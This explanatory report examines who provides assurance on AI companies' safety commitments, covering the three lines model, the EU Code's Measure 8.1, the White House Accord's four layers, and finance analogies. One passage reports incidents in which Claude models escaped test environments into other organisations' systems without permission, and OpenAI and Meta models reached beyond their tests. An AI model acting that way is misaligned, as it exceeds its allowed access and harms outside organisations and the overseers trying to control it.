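# Assurance roles in AI governance codes: who checks that a company keeps its safety commitments

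## What assurance means and who provides it inside a company

An assurance role in AI governance is a person, team or committee that checks whether a company keeps its safety commitments and reports the findings to the board. For example, a company might promise to test every new model, before release, for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. If a director asks shortly before a launch whether the company ran the tests, the head of testing has a stake in the answer, and the chief executive would mostly be passing on what the head of testing said. The board needs to hear from someone who has looked at the evidence and had no part in the tests.

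Promises like this one often come from a code, a published set of commitments that companies, called signatories, agree to follow. Two codes matter most for assurance roles. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the EU Code) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord) is a set of voluntary commitments that six US companies signed in September 2026. Both call for signatories to give someone the job of checking that the company keeps its commitments.

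A company usually sets out the details of its promise in a safety framework, its own document on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models, such as help with weapons, large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had published one by May 2025. Almost nobody except the people who carry out a framework knows whether the company follows it, and Homewood and colleagues count senior managers and directors among those who don't know.

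The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, defines a control as any action that management, the board or others take to manage risk and make the organisation more likely to meet its goals. Examples include the pre-release test, a rule that two executives must sign before launch, and the lock on the server that holds the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

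The IIA's glossary describes assurance as a statement meant to raise stakeholders' confidence in an organisation's governance, risk management and controls, judged against established criteria. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, add that evidence must back the statement. A checker can test a claim like "the company ran the four tests its framework lists, on the version it released", but "the model is safe" includes no criteria to check against. If the checker finds that the company didn't run the tests, the board knows what to ask for next.

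### The three lines model

Many companies outside AI divide this work using the three lines model, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). In this model, the board, or whichever body governs the organisation, answers to shareholders, customers and other outsiders for how the company behaves. It gives management the authority and money to run the business, and sets up a separate internal audit function to check how well management is doing this.

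The first line consists of the people who make the product and must manage and answer for its risks. In the company with the biological-weapons test, these are the researchers who train the model, the managers who ship it, and the team that runs the test required for release.

The second line consists of specialists who help manage risk and question how others manage it. A risk manager might ask why the test covers only questions in English. A compliance officer might keep the list of tests that the framework requires and follow up on late ones. These specialists can report directly to the board, and banking law often requires this, but they remain part of management. According to the IIA, second-line staff are never fully independent of management, regardless of whom they report to, because they take part in its decisions.

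Internal audit is the third line and examines the other two. For the biological-weapons test, an internal auditor would get the records, check that the test ran on the released version, and find out whether anyone answered the risk manager's objection. Internal audit's independence depends on accountability to the board, unrestricted access to people and data, and freedom from interference in planning and doing the work. In practice, the board hires and fires the chief audit executive (the head of internal audit), approves the audit plan and its budget, and meets the executive without management present. Outside firms can provide further assurance when a law requires it or when the board or management wants a second opinion.

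The lines describe kinds of work that happen at the same time. A single team can do both first-line and second-line work, but internal audit must stay out of management's decisions and decline to give assurance on anything it runs or recently ran.

The same idea has an older name, the "three lines of defence". According to Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), the UK's Financial Services Authority noted in 2003 that many firms already worked this way. The IIA issued its own version ten years later, which described the second line as oversight functions set up by management, such as compliance, risk management, security and quality. In 2020 the IIA dropped the word "defence". Its then president, Richard Chambers, said in the IIA's announcement (2020) that risk management "goes beyond mere defense", since a company also has to take risks to achieve anything. The 2020 version also grouped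 the first two lines under management, which made their separation from internal audit clearer.

The current version of the IIA's statement on the Three Lines Model dates from 8 July 2026. It addresses boards first and calls for safeguards whenever a chief audit executive takes on second-line duties (IIA, *Statements of Position*, 2026). It also distinguishes assurance from advice more firmly but keeps the model's core structure (Mims, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, 2026).

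The governance writer Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines*, welcomes an apparent shift in the second line from overseeing others to supporting them, though the 2020 text already mentioned expertise, support, monitoring and challenge. His stronger point is that the new version gives no examples of second-line functions and defines them so broadly that it no longer settles which teams belong. An information security team, for example, is hard to place because it designs and runs controls but also challenges how other teams handle risk. Safety teams at AI companies raise the same difficulty, so it makes sense to assign tasks to lines rather than whole teams.

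### The three lines inside an AI company

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) describes who would hold each role at an AI developer. First-line responsibility starts with a project's research lead, or with the product manager at a large technology company, and rises to a single executive, such as the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer. Schuett advises against splitting that top responsibility between executives because doing so dilutes it.

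In the proposal, the second line consists of the risk management team, under a chief risk officer, and the legal and compliance team, under a chief compliance or chief legal officer. In 2022, risk teams at the large technology companies mostly watched for lawsuits and bad publicity, and Schuett would rather widen their remit to include harm to society than create a new team alongside them. Most research labs had no risk team. Schuett leans against using technical safety, ethics and policy teams instead, though they look like natural candidates, because they rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management. That reason reflects habits at the time, so a company whose safety team does accept the responsibility could reasonably decide otherwise.

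Internal audit serves as the third line. Large technology companies already had an internal audit function and needed to extend it to AI. The labs generally had none and would have to create one, or at least give one person the job. An ethics board could share the work if it were independent of management.

The three lines model is popular, but that is weak evidence that it reduces risk, and Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it does. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals that Schuett cites, 75% said their organisation followed the model, though the figure leaves out people who had never heard of it. Internal audit on its own has somewhat better support. One survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinationals in Germany compared units within the same company and found that managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited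 ones. The sample was small, and the survey measured only perceived risk.

Critics also point out that second-line staff may see only what the first line chooses to show them, and may lack the expertise to challenge it. They add that when several groups share responsibility, each can assume that another is handling the problem. The model still helps a company assign work, but the company also has to show that the people assigned do it well.

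### Compliance, risk, internal audit and external audit

Four functions are easy to confuse, partly because they all check things. They differ in whom they report to and what work they must not take part in.

| Function | What it does | Whom it reports to | What it must not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance function | Advises on the laws, codes and policies that apply, and monitors whether staff follow them | Senior management, often with a direct line to the board | Present its monitoring as independent assurance |
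| Risk function | Helps teams identify and measure risks, and challenges their judgement | The chief executive and the board's risk committee, through the chief risk officer | Take over responsibility for a risk from the team that creates it |
| Internal audit | Examines governance, risk management and controls, including the compliance and risk functions | The board, usually through its audit committee; a senior manager for administration only | Make management's decisions, or give assurance on work it recently ran |
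| External audit | Examines a defined subject from outside the company | Whoever the law or the contract names, such as the board or a regulator | Check controls that it designed or sold |

A team's title can mislead readers about which line it belongs to. A legal and compliance team that only advises is in the second line, but Schuett notes that the same team moves into the first line once it is responsible for ensuring compliance. If a model needs the compliance officer's approval before release, that officer is operating a control, and somebody else should examine it.

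Outside firms can also blur the line between internal and external audit. A company can hire a firm to staff its internal audit function, and that firm then works through the board's audit plan as an in-house team would. An external auditor in the ordinary sense comes in for a particular engagement and then leaves. Schuett regards external audit as a complement to internal audit but a poor replacement for it, because outsiders may lack context, companies may withhold sensitive research, and the results usually cover a single point in time.

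### What a check asks, and how sure it can be

Homewood and colleagues distinguish strictly between compliance reviews and adequacy reviews. A compliance review checks whether the company did what its commitments require. An adequacy review checks whether those commitments, and the way the company carries them out, are good enough to contain the risk. In the biological-weapons case, a compliance review would check whether the company ran every test in its framework before the release date. An adequacy review would check whether a model that passes those tests could still give a novice serious help.

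A company can do well on compliance and badly on safety, or the reverse. It might run every promised test on time, but with tests that any determined user could get round. Or it might replace a promised test with a better one, which would breach the framework but possibly improve safety. A board that asks only about compliance will get a favourable report in the first case and an unfavourable one in the second.

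The vocabulary is not fully settled. Schuett calls risk management "inadequate" when it wastes resources, which is a question of efficiency. Homewood and colleagues prefer "review" for checks against voluntary standards and "audit" for more formal checks, typically against legal duties. Internal auditors call most of their work auditing, whichever kind of standard they check against.

Auditors also examine each control in two ways, as Gomez and colleagues describe. They check its design effectiveness, which is whether it would manage the risk if everyone followed it, and its operating effectiveness, which is whether it works in practice. Before its 2017 data breach, for example, the credit bureau Equifax had risk registers and written procedures for handling incidents. The procedures would have looked in order to a reviewer who asked only to see them, but Equifax left known weaknesses in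 its software unpatched until attackers exploited them.

Assurance also varies in how confident the checker is. Accountants distinguish limited from reasonable assurance, and the international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial statements is the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). For reasonable assurance, the stronger kind, the examiner gathers enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely, then states the conclusion positively: "We inspected the logs of every required test and reran a sample, and we conclude that the company tested the released model as its framework requires."

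Limited assurance involves less work, mainly asking questions and analyzing the figures. The assurer concludes only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a problem, as a guide from Ciferi words it. For the AI company, the conclusion might read, "We interviewed the testing team and read its summary, and found nothing to suggest that it skipped a test." A busy director can easily take that for the stronger conclusion. Gomez and colleagues give restricted access to evidence as one reason for settling on limited assurance, and AI companies have good security reasons to restrict access, so the difference is likely to come up often at these companies.

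### When the tester certifies the test

At a small lab, one safety lead might write the biological-weapons tests, run them on the new model, and sign the statement telling the board that the model passed. Even a lead who is honest and good at the job could miss a weakness this way. For example, the tests might put only single questions to the model in English, and the model might refuse every one, while a user who spread the same request over twenty messages would get further. If the lead did not think of that when writing the tests, and so does not think of it when running them or signing the statement, the board will be told that the model passed and will not learn of the weakness.

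Pressure on the lead makes this worse, because any fault the lead reports is in the lead's own work and may delay a launch that colleagues have spent months on. If a test crashes halfway through, the lead can decide that the completed half was enough without anyone else knowing there was a decision to make.

The IIA calls statements from management, such as the lead's, "attestations." It considers them useful because they draw on direct experience, but holds that internal audit's independence makes its assurance more objective. The board should therefore keep asking the lead for a statement but get its assurance from someone else.

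At a small lab, having someone other than the safety lead check the tests can be difficult, because the lead may be the only employee who understands them. Compliance is easier to hand over, since a careful person with no background in biology can use the logs to confirm that the tests were run on the right version before the release. Judging whether the tests would catch a dangerous model requires someone who could have written them, and the lab may have to bring that person in from outside.

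Moving the lead into internal audit would not help at first, because the lead would be checking tests they had just written. Gomez and colleagues warn that auditors drawn from safety teams may end up examining controls they recently helped design, unless the company imposes a cooling-off period. If internal audit has been running the activity itself, the IIA requires a qualified third party to provide the assurance.

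## What the AI codes ask signatories to set up

Of the two main codes, the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (drafting led by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues as chairs and vice-chairs) has the more detailed rules on assurance. They are in its Safety and Security chapter, which covers companies whose general-purpose models carry systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk that arises from the most capable models. The chapter has ten commitments, each with numbered measures on how to carry it out. Measure 8.1 creates the assurance role, and several other measures affect how well its holder can do the job.

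Following the Code isn't conclusive evidence that a company complies with the AI Act. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, can still look at what the company does. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), by one of the Code's vice-chairs, presents the full text in an easier online format with explanations from the drafters, but only the official PDFs are authoritative.

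### The four responsibilities in Measure 8.1

Measure 8.1 requires signatories to define who is responsible for managing systemic risk at every level of the company. It lists four responsibilities:

- Oversight: overseeing how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk.
- Ownership: managing the risks themselves, including the response to serious incidents.
- Support and monitoring: helping the people who manage the risks, and keeping watch on how they do it.
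- Assurance: telling the board or another independent body whether the company's risk processes and measures are adequate.

The list closely follows the three lines model. Owners are the first line, support and monitoring is the second, assurance is the third, and the board oversees all three. A signatory can add responsibilities but can't drop any on the list, because the chapter's glossary defines any list that follows "including" as a minimum.

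The Code's term for the board is the "management body in its supervisory function". The phrase is clumsy because company law differs between European countries. In some companies a supervisory board oversees a separate management board, while in others executives sit on the same board as the directors who oversee them. Assurance has to go to the people who oversee management, so a report that reaches only the chief executive would not meet the measure.

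The company then spreads the four responsibilities across five levels: the board or another independent body, the executives, the operational teams, internal assurance providers such as an internal audit function, and external assurance providers such as third-party auditors. Both kinds of assurance provider are included only "if available".

The measure also describes an arrangement that the AI Office will presume to be good enough. The arrangement has one condition for each responsibility, with lighter versions for small and medium-sized enterprises and for small mid-caps, which are slightly larger.

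| Responsibility | Who holds it in a larger company | Lighter rule for a smaller company |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A specific board committee, such as the risk or audit committee, or one or more suitable independent bodies | Mainly one board member |
| Ownership | Executives who run research, products or similar work, with duties passed down to operational managers | None |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products | At least one executive |
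| Assurance | A "relevant party", such as the chief audit executive, with support from an internal audit function or equivalent, and external assurance as appropriate | The board periodically assesses the company's risk processes and measures itself |

A company must meet all four conditions to get the presumption. It can organise itself differently, but then it must be ready to explain to the AI Office why its arrangement fulfils the measure.

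### Who can hold the assurance role

Besides the chief audit executive, the examples of a relevant party are a head of internal audit and "a relevant sub-committee". The sub-committee fits oddly, since the next sentence calls the holder of the role "this individual". A board could, for instance, let its audit committee give assurance to its risk committee. But directors who meet a few times a year won't collect test logs themselves, so a committee in this role would depend heavily on audit staff.

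The assurance condition also contains no explicit rule on independence, so a company that wants a clear one will have to write its own. The executive in charge of support and monitoring must not run research or product development, but Measure 8.1 sets no such limit for the assurance holder. Read literally, it would let a head of research give the board assurance about tests that the research department designed. That reading would be hard to defend, because the chapter's recitals require signatories to interpret every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. All the named examples are also people or bodies that are normally independent of the work they check.

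The Code adds "or equivalent" after "internal audit function", which gives a company without an audit department some flexibility, but it doesn't define what counts as equivalent. The IIA's conditions for the independence of internal audit are a sensible test. A safety team that reports to the head of research would fail it because the team doesn't answer to the board.

### What "if available" and "appropriate" leave open

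"If available" in the list of five levels probably means that the list doesn't require a company without internal auditors to hire any. The company must still give somebody responsibility for assurance, though, and without assurance providers the remaining candidates are the board, the executives and the operational teams. The executives and teams would usually be checking their own work. The company also loses the presumption, which depends on having an internal audit function or an equivalent, unless it is small enough for the lighter rule.

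The glossary limits a company's discretion under "as appropriate" by defining "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. External assurance is therefore arguably required if a company's own auditors can't judge whether its biological-weapons tests would catch a dangerous model but an outside specialist could. A company whose own auditors have that expertise has a better case for not getting external assurance.

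Under the definition, a company can reach that standard through best practices, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Samwald and colleagues define best practice as whatever providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk. This makes the standard partly circular, since if few AI companies have a strong internal audit function, a newcomer can argue that best practice doesn't include one. According to the recitals, however, appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a company can conclusively rule out systemic risk with something less advanced.

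The provisions on outside auditors have a similar gap. The glossary defines "independent external" strictly, covering only people and firms with no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory. Measure 8.1 instead refers to "external assurance", with third-party auditors as the example, so the strict definition doesn't clearly apply to a firm that a signatory hires to provide it. A signatory can avoid the question by choosing a firm that meets the definition.

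### The lighter rule for smaller companies

Under the Code, a smaller company doesn't have to give anyone a separate assurance role. The board checks the risk processes itself from time to time, for example by approving the company's framework assessment, which the company carries out at least once a year.

This means a forty-person lab doesn't have to hire a chief audit executive, but it also brings back the problem of people certifying their own work. If the safety lead writes the assessment and the directors approve it, the board is relying entirely on the lead's account. The rule on support and monitoring is also weaker for smaller companies. The sentence covering them doesn't repeat the ban on running research or products, so the same person could apparently build the model and monitor its risks.

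A small company's model can be just as dangerous as a large one's, and the Code partly allows for this. The whole presumption applies only "as appropriate for the systemic risks" of the company's models, so a small lab with a very capable model can't safely rely on its size. Such a lab could pay an outside specialist for a few days' work before each major release. The specialist would rerun a sample of the tests and report directly to a non-executive director.

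### Whether a compliance check is enough

Measure 8.1 calls for assurance about the "adequacy" of the company's processes and measures, so a compliance review would not satisfy it on its own. For example, it would not be enough for the holder of the assurance role to check the logs before a launch and confirm that the company ran every biological-weapons test in its framework.

Measure 1.3, on reviewing the framework, supports this reading. It separates "framework adequacy" from "framework adherence", which matches Homewood and colleagues' distinction between adequacy and compliance reviews. The drafters evidently knew the difference when they chose the word "adequacy" for the assurance role.

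Measure 1.3 requires the company to reassess the adequacy of its framework at least every twelve months, because models change quickly. Tests that were hard for last year's model may be too easy to show what this year's can do. The company therefore has to check more than adherence, even if it judged the framework adequate when it approved it.

The holder also has to check compliance. Strong tests give little protection if staff skip half of them when a launch is running late. To report that the company's measures are adequate, the holder therefore needs evidence that they would work and that staff carry them out. This takes technical expertise as well as audit skills, so a compliance officer without technical expertise could do only part of the role.

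The holder of this duty gives assurance about processes and measures, and doesn't have to declare a model safe. Measure 8.1 doesn't specify how often the holder must report or whether limited assurance is enough. A board should settle both when it makes the appointment. Otherwise it may find out just before a launch that the assurance it paid for consists of only a few interviews and a summary.

### The annual review, resources, culture and records

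The framework assessment in Measure 1.3 gives the holder a natural time to report each year. A signatory has to carry one out every twelve months after it releases a model, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework or the company's adherence to it. Examples include a big change in how the company develops models, safeguards that have become less effective, and a serious incident or near miss. The incident can involve a similar model from another company, so the holder has to follow what goes wrong at competitors.

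The adequacy part of the assessment must cover both the present and how the company expects to develop, release and use its models over the next twelve months. The adherence part must record every instance of non-adherence since the last assessment, the reasons for it, and anything the company needs to do to continue adhering. If these point to future breaches, the company must write a plan to fix them.

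Measure 1.3 doesn't name who should do this work. It is better for the chief risk officer's team to write the assessment and for the assurance holder to test it. The holder knows the subject well enough to write it, but would then have nothing independent to add when the board asks whether the assessment is right. To test it, the holder could pick ten requirements from the framework and trace each one to the logs. If the team reported no breaches and the holder finds two, the board learns about the breaches and also that the team missed them or left them out.

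A signatory's framework must describe how the company allocates responsibility for systemic risk. The company must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework or an update to it, so the Office will know who is formally responsible for what. Measure 1.4, which sets this deadline, doesn't mention the framework assessment or the holder's reports.

Measure 8.2 requires the board and executives to oversee whether everyone with a responsibility under Measure 8.1 gets enough staff, money, access to information and computing power. Computing power is an unusual item in a governance rule, but a holder who wants to rerun a sample of the biological-weapons tests needs it, along with access to the model. Without both, the holder can only read what the testing team wrote. The Code requires resources to be appropriate to the risk but gives no figures.

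Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture, and this is as close as the Code comes to protecting the assurance holder. It lists seven indicators of such a culture, though a company doesn't have to meet every one. One is that staff who assess risk have enough independence, and the right incentives, to be unbiased. Others are that people can challenge decisions about risk, that anonymous surveys show staff are comfortable raising concerns, and that the company doesn't retaliate against anyone who reports systemic risks to the authorities. None covers who can dismiss the holder or set the holder's pay. The indicators still give the holder useful things to check, since survey results and the number of reports through internal channels are fairly easy to obtain.

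Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep records, including detailed descriptions of their model evaluations and safety mitigations, for at least ten years after releasing a model. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk management and their reasons for relying on a particular practice. The AI Office can ask for all of this. The holder can use the same records as evidence. However, the company doesn't have to keep them in one place, so finding them may take much of the first review. The Code doesn't state whether the holder's own reports and working papers count as records. A company that wants to prove it has a working assurance role will need them, so it should keep them for the same ten years.

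### Changes from the third draft, and who signed

The third draft of the Code, from March 2025, had sixteen commitments on safety and security, and the final version of July 2025 has ten. The drafters merged several of them. Adequacy assessments, which had their own commitment in the draft, are now part of Measure 1.3. The draft's separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who report systemic risks is now only one of the examples in Measure 8.3. This weakens the promise for anyone in an assurance role, although the recitals make clear that the EU's whistleblower directive still applies.

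The European Commission's August 2025 list of signatories to the Code included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI later also signed the White House Accord, so an assurance role at any of these four companies has to fit the wording of both documents.

### The four layers of the White House Accord

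The Accord is much shorter than the EU Code. It is two pages long, and one of those pages is for signatures, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) gives much of the wording:

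1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
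4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Recent incidents prompted the mention of hacking. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their tests.

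The second layer is the closest match to the EU Code's assurance role, but it checks whether controls operate as intended, and a control can do that and still be too weak. Suppose a company intends its biological-weapons test to put fifty questions to the model in English. If the test does that every time, both the internal team and the external auditor can report no problems, even if the test is inadequate. The first layer calls for "robust" controls, but the Accord doesn't clearly ask anyone to check that they are robust. A team that does only what the Accord's wording requires could therefore fall short of the EU Code, which requires assurance about whether controls are adequate.

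The Accord also leaves unclear which line the internal team belongs to. The fourth layer refers to "internal and external auditors", which suggests that the team is a form of internal audit. But the team must also ensure that the company fixes problems, and if it makes the repairs itself, it will later be checking its own work. The safer reading is that the research and product teams make the repairs and the internal team follows up on them. The Accord does not require the internal team to be independent, so a company could place it under the executive whose controls it checks.

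The Accord requires the external auditor and the board committee to be independent but doesn't define the word. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap. The Accord doesn't specify who is qualified to do the assessments or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different rigour. An assessor could agree to a narrow scope, or examine controls it had helped design, and still produce a favourable report. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, and reports that list what the assessor left out. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from such rules, but the gap is visible in the Accord's text.

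President Trump called the Accord morally binding. But Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a news report that calls it nonbinding, and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The companies did agree to keep meeting to update their standards. They also accepted that it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

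### The deadlines of December 2026

The Accord originally had no dates. On 3 December 2026 the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that monitors the safety of its models |
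| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance |

Under the schedule, a company can hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for its controls. This is awkward for the auditor, who needs criteria to check against. The auditor could start from the company's existing safety framework or spend January commenting on the draft standards, but an auditor who helps write the standards is less independent when judging them.

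The description of the internal team has also changed. In the Accord, the team checks that controls are working, but in the December list it monitors model safety, which could mean running the controls itself. A company that wants to honour both versions should have one group monitor the models and another check the monitoring. The board meeting is only a target, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline by the end of January without its board having seen any audit findings.

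### The Seoul commitments and US state law

The idea that AI companies should assign these duties is older than either code. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to develop internal accountability and governance frameworks, and to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to keep their other promises. They also agreed to explain how, if at all, outsiders help assess whether they follow their safety frameworks. The commitments don't specify an assurance role or require anyone to report to the board.

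California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries it out, and how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. The company chooses its own governance practices, and the law as signed doesn't require an independent audit. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 with an agreement to amend it, takes a similar approach.

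SB 53 requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report concerns about catastrophic risk, and to share those reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether the company follows its framework. This gives directors a good reason to want an independent check before the company says it is following the framework.

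| Instrument | Role required | Independence | Who receives reports | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter | A party that gives assurance on whether risk processes and measures are adequate; in smaller companies the board can do this itself | Implied by the examples, with no explicit rule for the holder | The board or another independent body | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the binding AI Act |
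| White House Accord | An internal checking team, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee | Required of the auditor and the committee but undefined; not required of the team | The board committee | Voluntary |
| Seoul commitments | Assigned roles and responsibilities, with no specific assurance role | Not specified | Not specified | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Internal governance practices that the company chooses and describes | Not specified | Officers and directors, for employees' concerns | Binding law |

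## How finance divides the work between compliance officers and internal auditors

The EU Code and the Accord leave companies to decide who can dismiss the person in the assurance role, what that person may see, and whether anyone checks their work. Finance has had rules on most of these questions for years. Those rules separate compliance from internal audit, two functions that a young AI company might be tempted to merge.

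International guidance for banks separates the work of compliance officers and internal auditors most clearly. US rules for investment funds do more to protect the compliance officer from management, and a UK regime makes the heads of compliance and internal audit personally answerable to regulators.

### Banks: internal audit checks the compliance function

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, writes standards for banks around the world. Its decisions have no legal force, so it relies on its members to apply them. The Committee's *Compliance and the compliance function in banks* (2005) contains ten principles, and its *The internal audit function in banks* (2012) contains twenty that draw on lessons from the financial crisis.

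In February, the Basel Committee (2026) published a draft that consolidates all its guidance and cuts the volume by about 75%. The Committee does not intend the draft to add new expectations. The new chapter on *Compliance functions* (2026) reduces the ten principles to eight but keeps almost all of their substance.

Under the 2005 principles, senior managers are responsible for managing compliance risk, which is the risk of penalties, losses or a damaged reputation from breaking the rules. The compliance function helps them do this. Its staff advise on new products, write guidance for colleagues, test whether people follow the rules, and report breaches to management. These rules include laws, voluntary industry codes and the bank's own code of conduct. By the same definition, a compliance team at an AI company would cover the EU Code and the company's safety framework.

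The Basel Committee expects the compliance function to be independent. This requires a formal status, set out in a document that all staff receive, and one head with overall responsibility. Compliance staff should have no conflicting duties, and should be able to talk to any employee and see any file they need without waiting for a manager to ask.

A bank's head of compliance should not run a business line. If the head isn't a senior manager, they should report to a senior manager who doesn't run one either. Compliance officers' pay can depend on the results of the whole bank, but not on those of the business line they monitor. That distinction is less useful at an AI company that earns most of its money from one family of models, because a bonus linked to company results or a large shareholding could give a compliance officer nearly as strong a reason to want a launch as the product team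 has.

Compliance staff normally report to senior management, but they have the right to go straight to the board when it seems necessary. The Committee also suggests that the board meet the head of compliance at least once a year. If the head leaves, both the board and the bank's supervisor should learn why. This makes it awkward for managers to push out a troublesome officer, but doesn't prevent it.

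Internal auditors are more independent of management than compliance officers are. According to the Basel Committee's *Internal audit and control frameworks* (2026), the consolidated version of the 2012 principles, auditors should not design, select, implement or operate controls, although managers can ask for their views. Compliance officers face no such ban and are expected to propose better procedures when they find weak ones. Auditors promptly report significant findings to management so that managers can fix the problems, and then tell the board which ones remain unfixed.

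A charter approved by the board gives the auditors "full and unconditional access" to the bank's records, files and data, including the minutes of decision-making bodies. Minutes could be very useful at an AI company. Logs might show that a model passed its tests, while the minutes of the launch meeting show that executives had settled the release date before seeing any results.

The charter also has to specify when auditors can do advisory work, because the people who understand a problem best are often asked to help solve it. An auditor who finds that the biological-weapons tests are weak can explain why, but shouldn't write the new ones.

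Internal auditors also have a duty to report certain disagreements. If senior managers and the risk function hold significantly different views of how much risk the bank faces, and the risk function hasn't told the board, the head of internal audit should do so. At an AI company, a risk manager might think the biological-weapons tests are too easy while the chief scientist thinks they are fine. Even if the auditor couldn't tell who was right, they could make sure the directors knew about the dispute before approving a launch.

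Principle 8 of the 2005 paper requires internal audit to review the compliance function periodically, so the two functions must be separate. Because both carry out tests, the bank should also put in writing which tests each one does.

Suppose a compliance officer at an AI company keeps a list of the tests the company's framework requires. Before a launch, the officer confirms that all twelve tests on the list took place. An internal auditor then checks the framework itself and finds a thirteenth test, which the officer left off the list months ago. If the same person did both jobs, they would probably use the faulty list for both checks and miss the omission.

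The Basel Committee expects a bank's internal auditors to have, as a team, the expertise to examine everything the bank does. Where they lack knowledge, they can bring in outside specialists or "guest auditors" from other parts of the bank. Outside specialists should not have recently advised the area they examine, and should not sell it consulting services afterward. Large banks should still do most audit work with their own staff and outsource only particular tasks. AI companies will probably need more outside help than banks do, because so few people understand tests for dangerous capabilities.

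### US funds: only the board can remove the compliance officer

In 2003 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was investigating fund managers who had let favoured investors trade at other investors' expense. In one practice, market timing, investors move in and out of a fund quickly, often to profit from out-of-date prices, and long-term investors bear the cost.

A US fund typically has a board but no employees, and pays an outside firm, the investment adviser, to run it. According to the SEC's *Compliance Programs of Investment Companies and Investment Advisers*, compliance staff at some advisers had noticed the market timing and reported it to their executives, who let it continue because the traders brought them other business. The SEC thought some of these staff had no access to the fund's directors. Others may have felt unable to approach the board once their own managers had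 overruled them.

A safety lead who objects to a launch and loses the argument is in much the same position. The SEC's answer was Rule 38a-1, which requires each fund to have a chief compliance officer and puts the fund's board in control of the job. FindLaw reproduces the rule, whose main protections are:

- The board, including a majority of its independent directors, must approve the officer's appointment and pay.
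- Nobody can remove the officer without the approval of the board and a majority of its independent directors.
- The officer must give the board a written report at least once a year.
- The officer must meet the independent directors separately at least once a year.
- Nobody who works for the fund, its adviser or its main distributor may coerce, manipulate or mislead the officer.

The annual report must explain how the fund's policies have worked, what has changed, and what further changes the officer recommends. It must also cover every "material compliance matter", meaning anything the directors would reasonably need to know to oversee compliance. This includes weaknesses in the design of a policy as well as violations. An AI company's version of the report would have to include tests that any determined user could get round, even if staff had run every one on time.

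The separate meeting lets the officer speak without managers in the room. The SEC wanted the officer to be able to raise doubts about management's cooperation. A director could usefully ask at such a meeting whether anyone had refused the officer a document.

The SEC decided against making the officer work only for the fund. It argued that an outsider would depend on information filtered by the adviser's senior managers, and that nobody would consult the outsider before making a business decision. An officer employed by the adviser can hear directly from the trading desk. The SEC accepted that this arrangement creates a conflict of interest, and relied on the fund board's power to dismiss the officer to manage it. An officer who hid a serious failure would risk losing the job, and other funds' boards would be unlikely to hire them.

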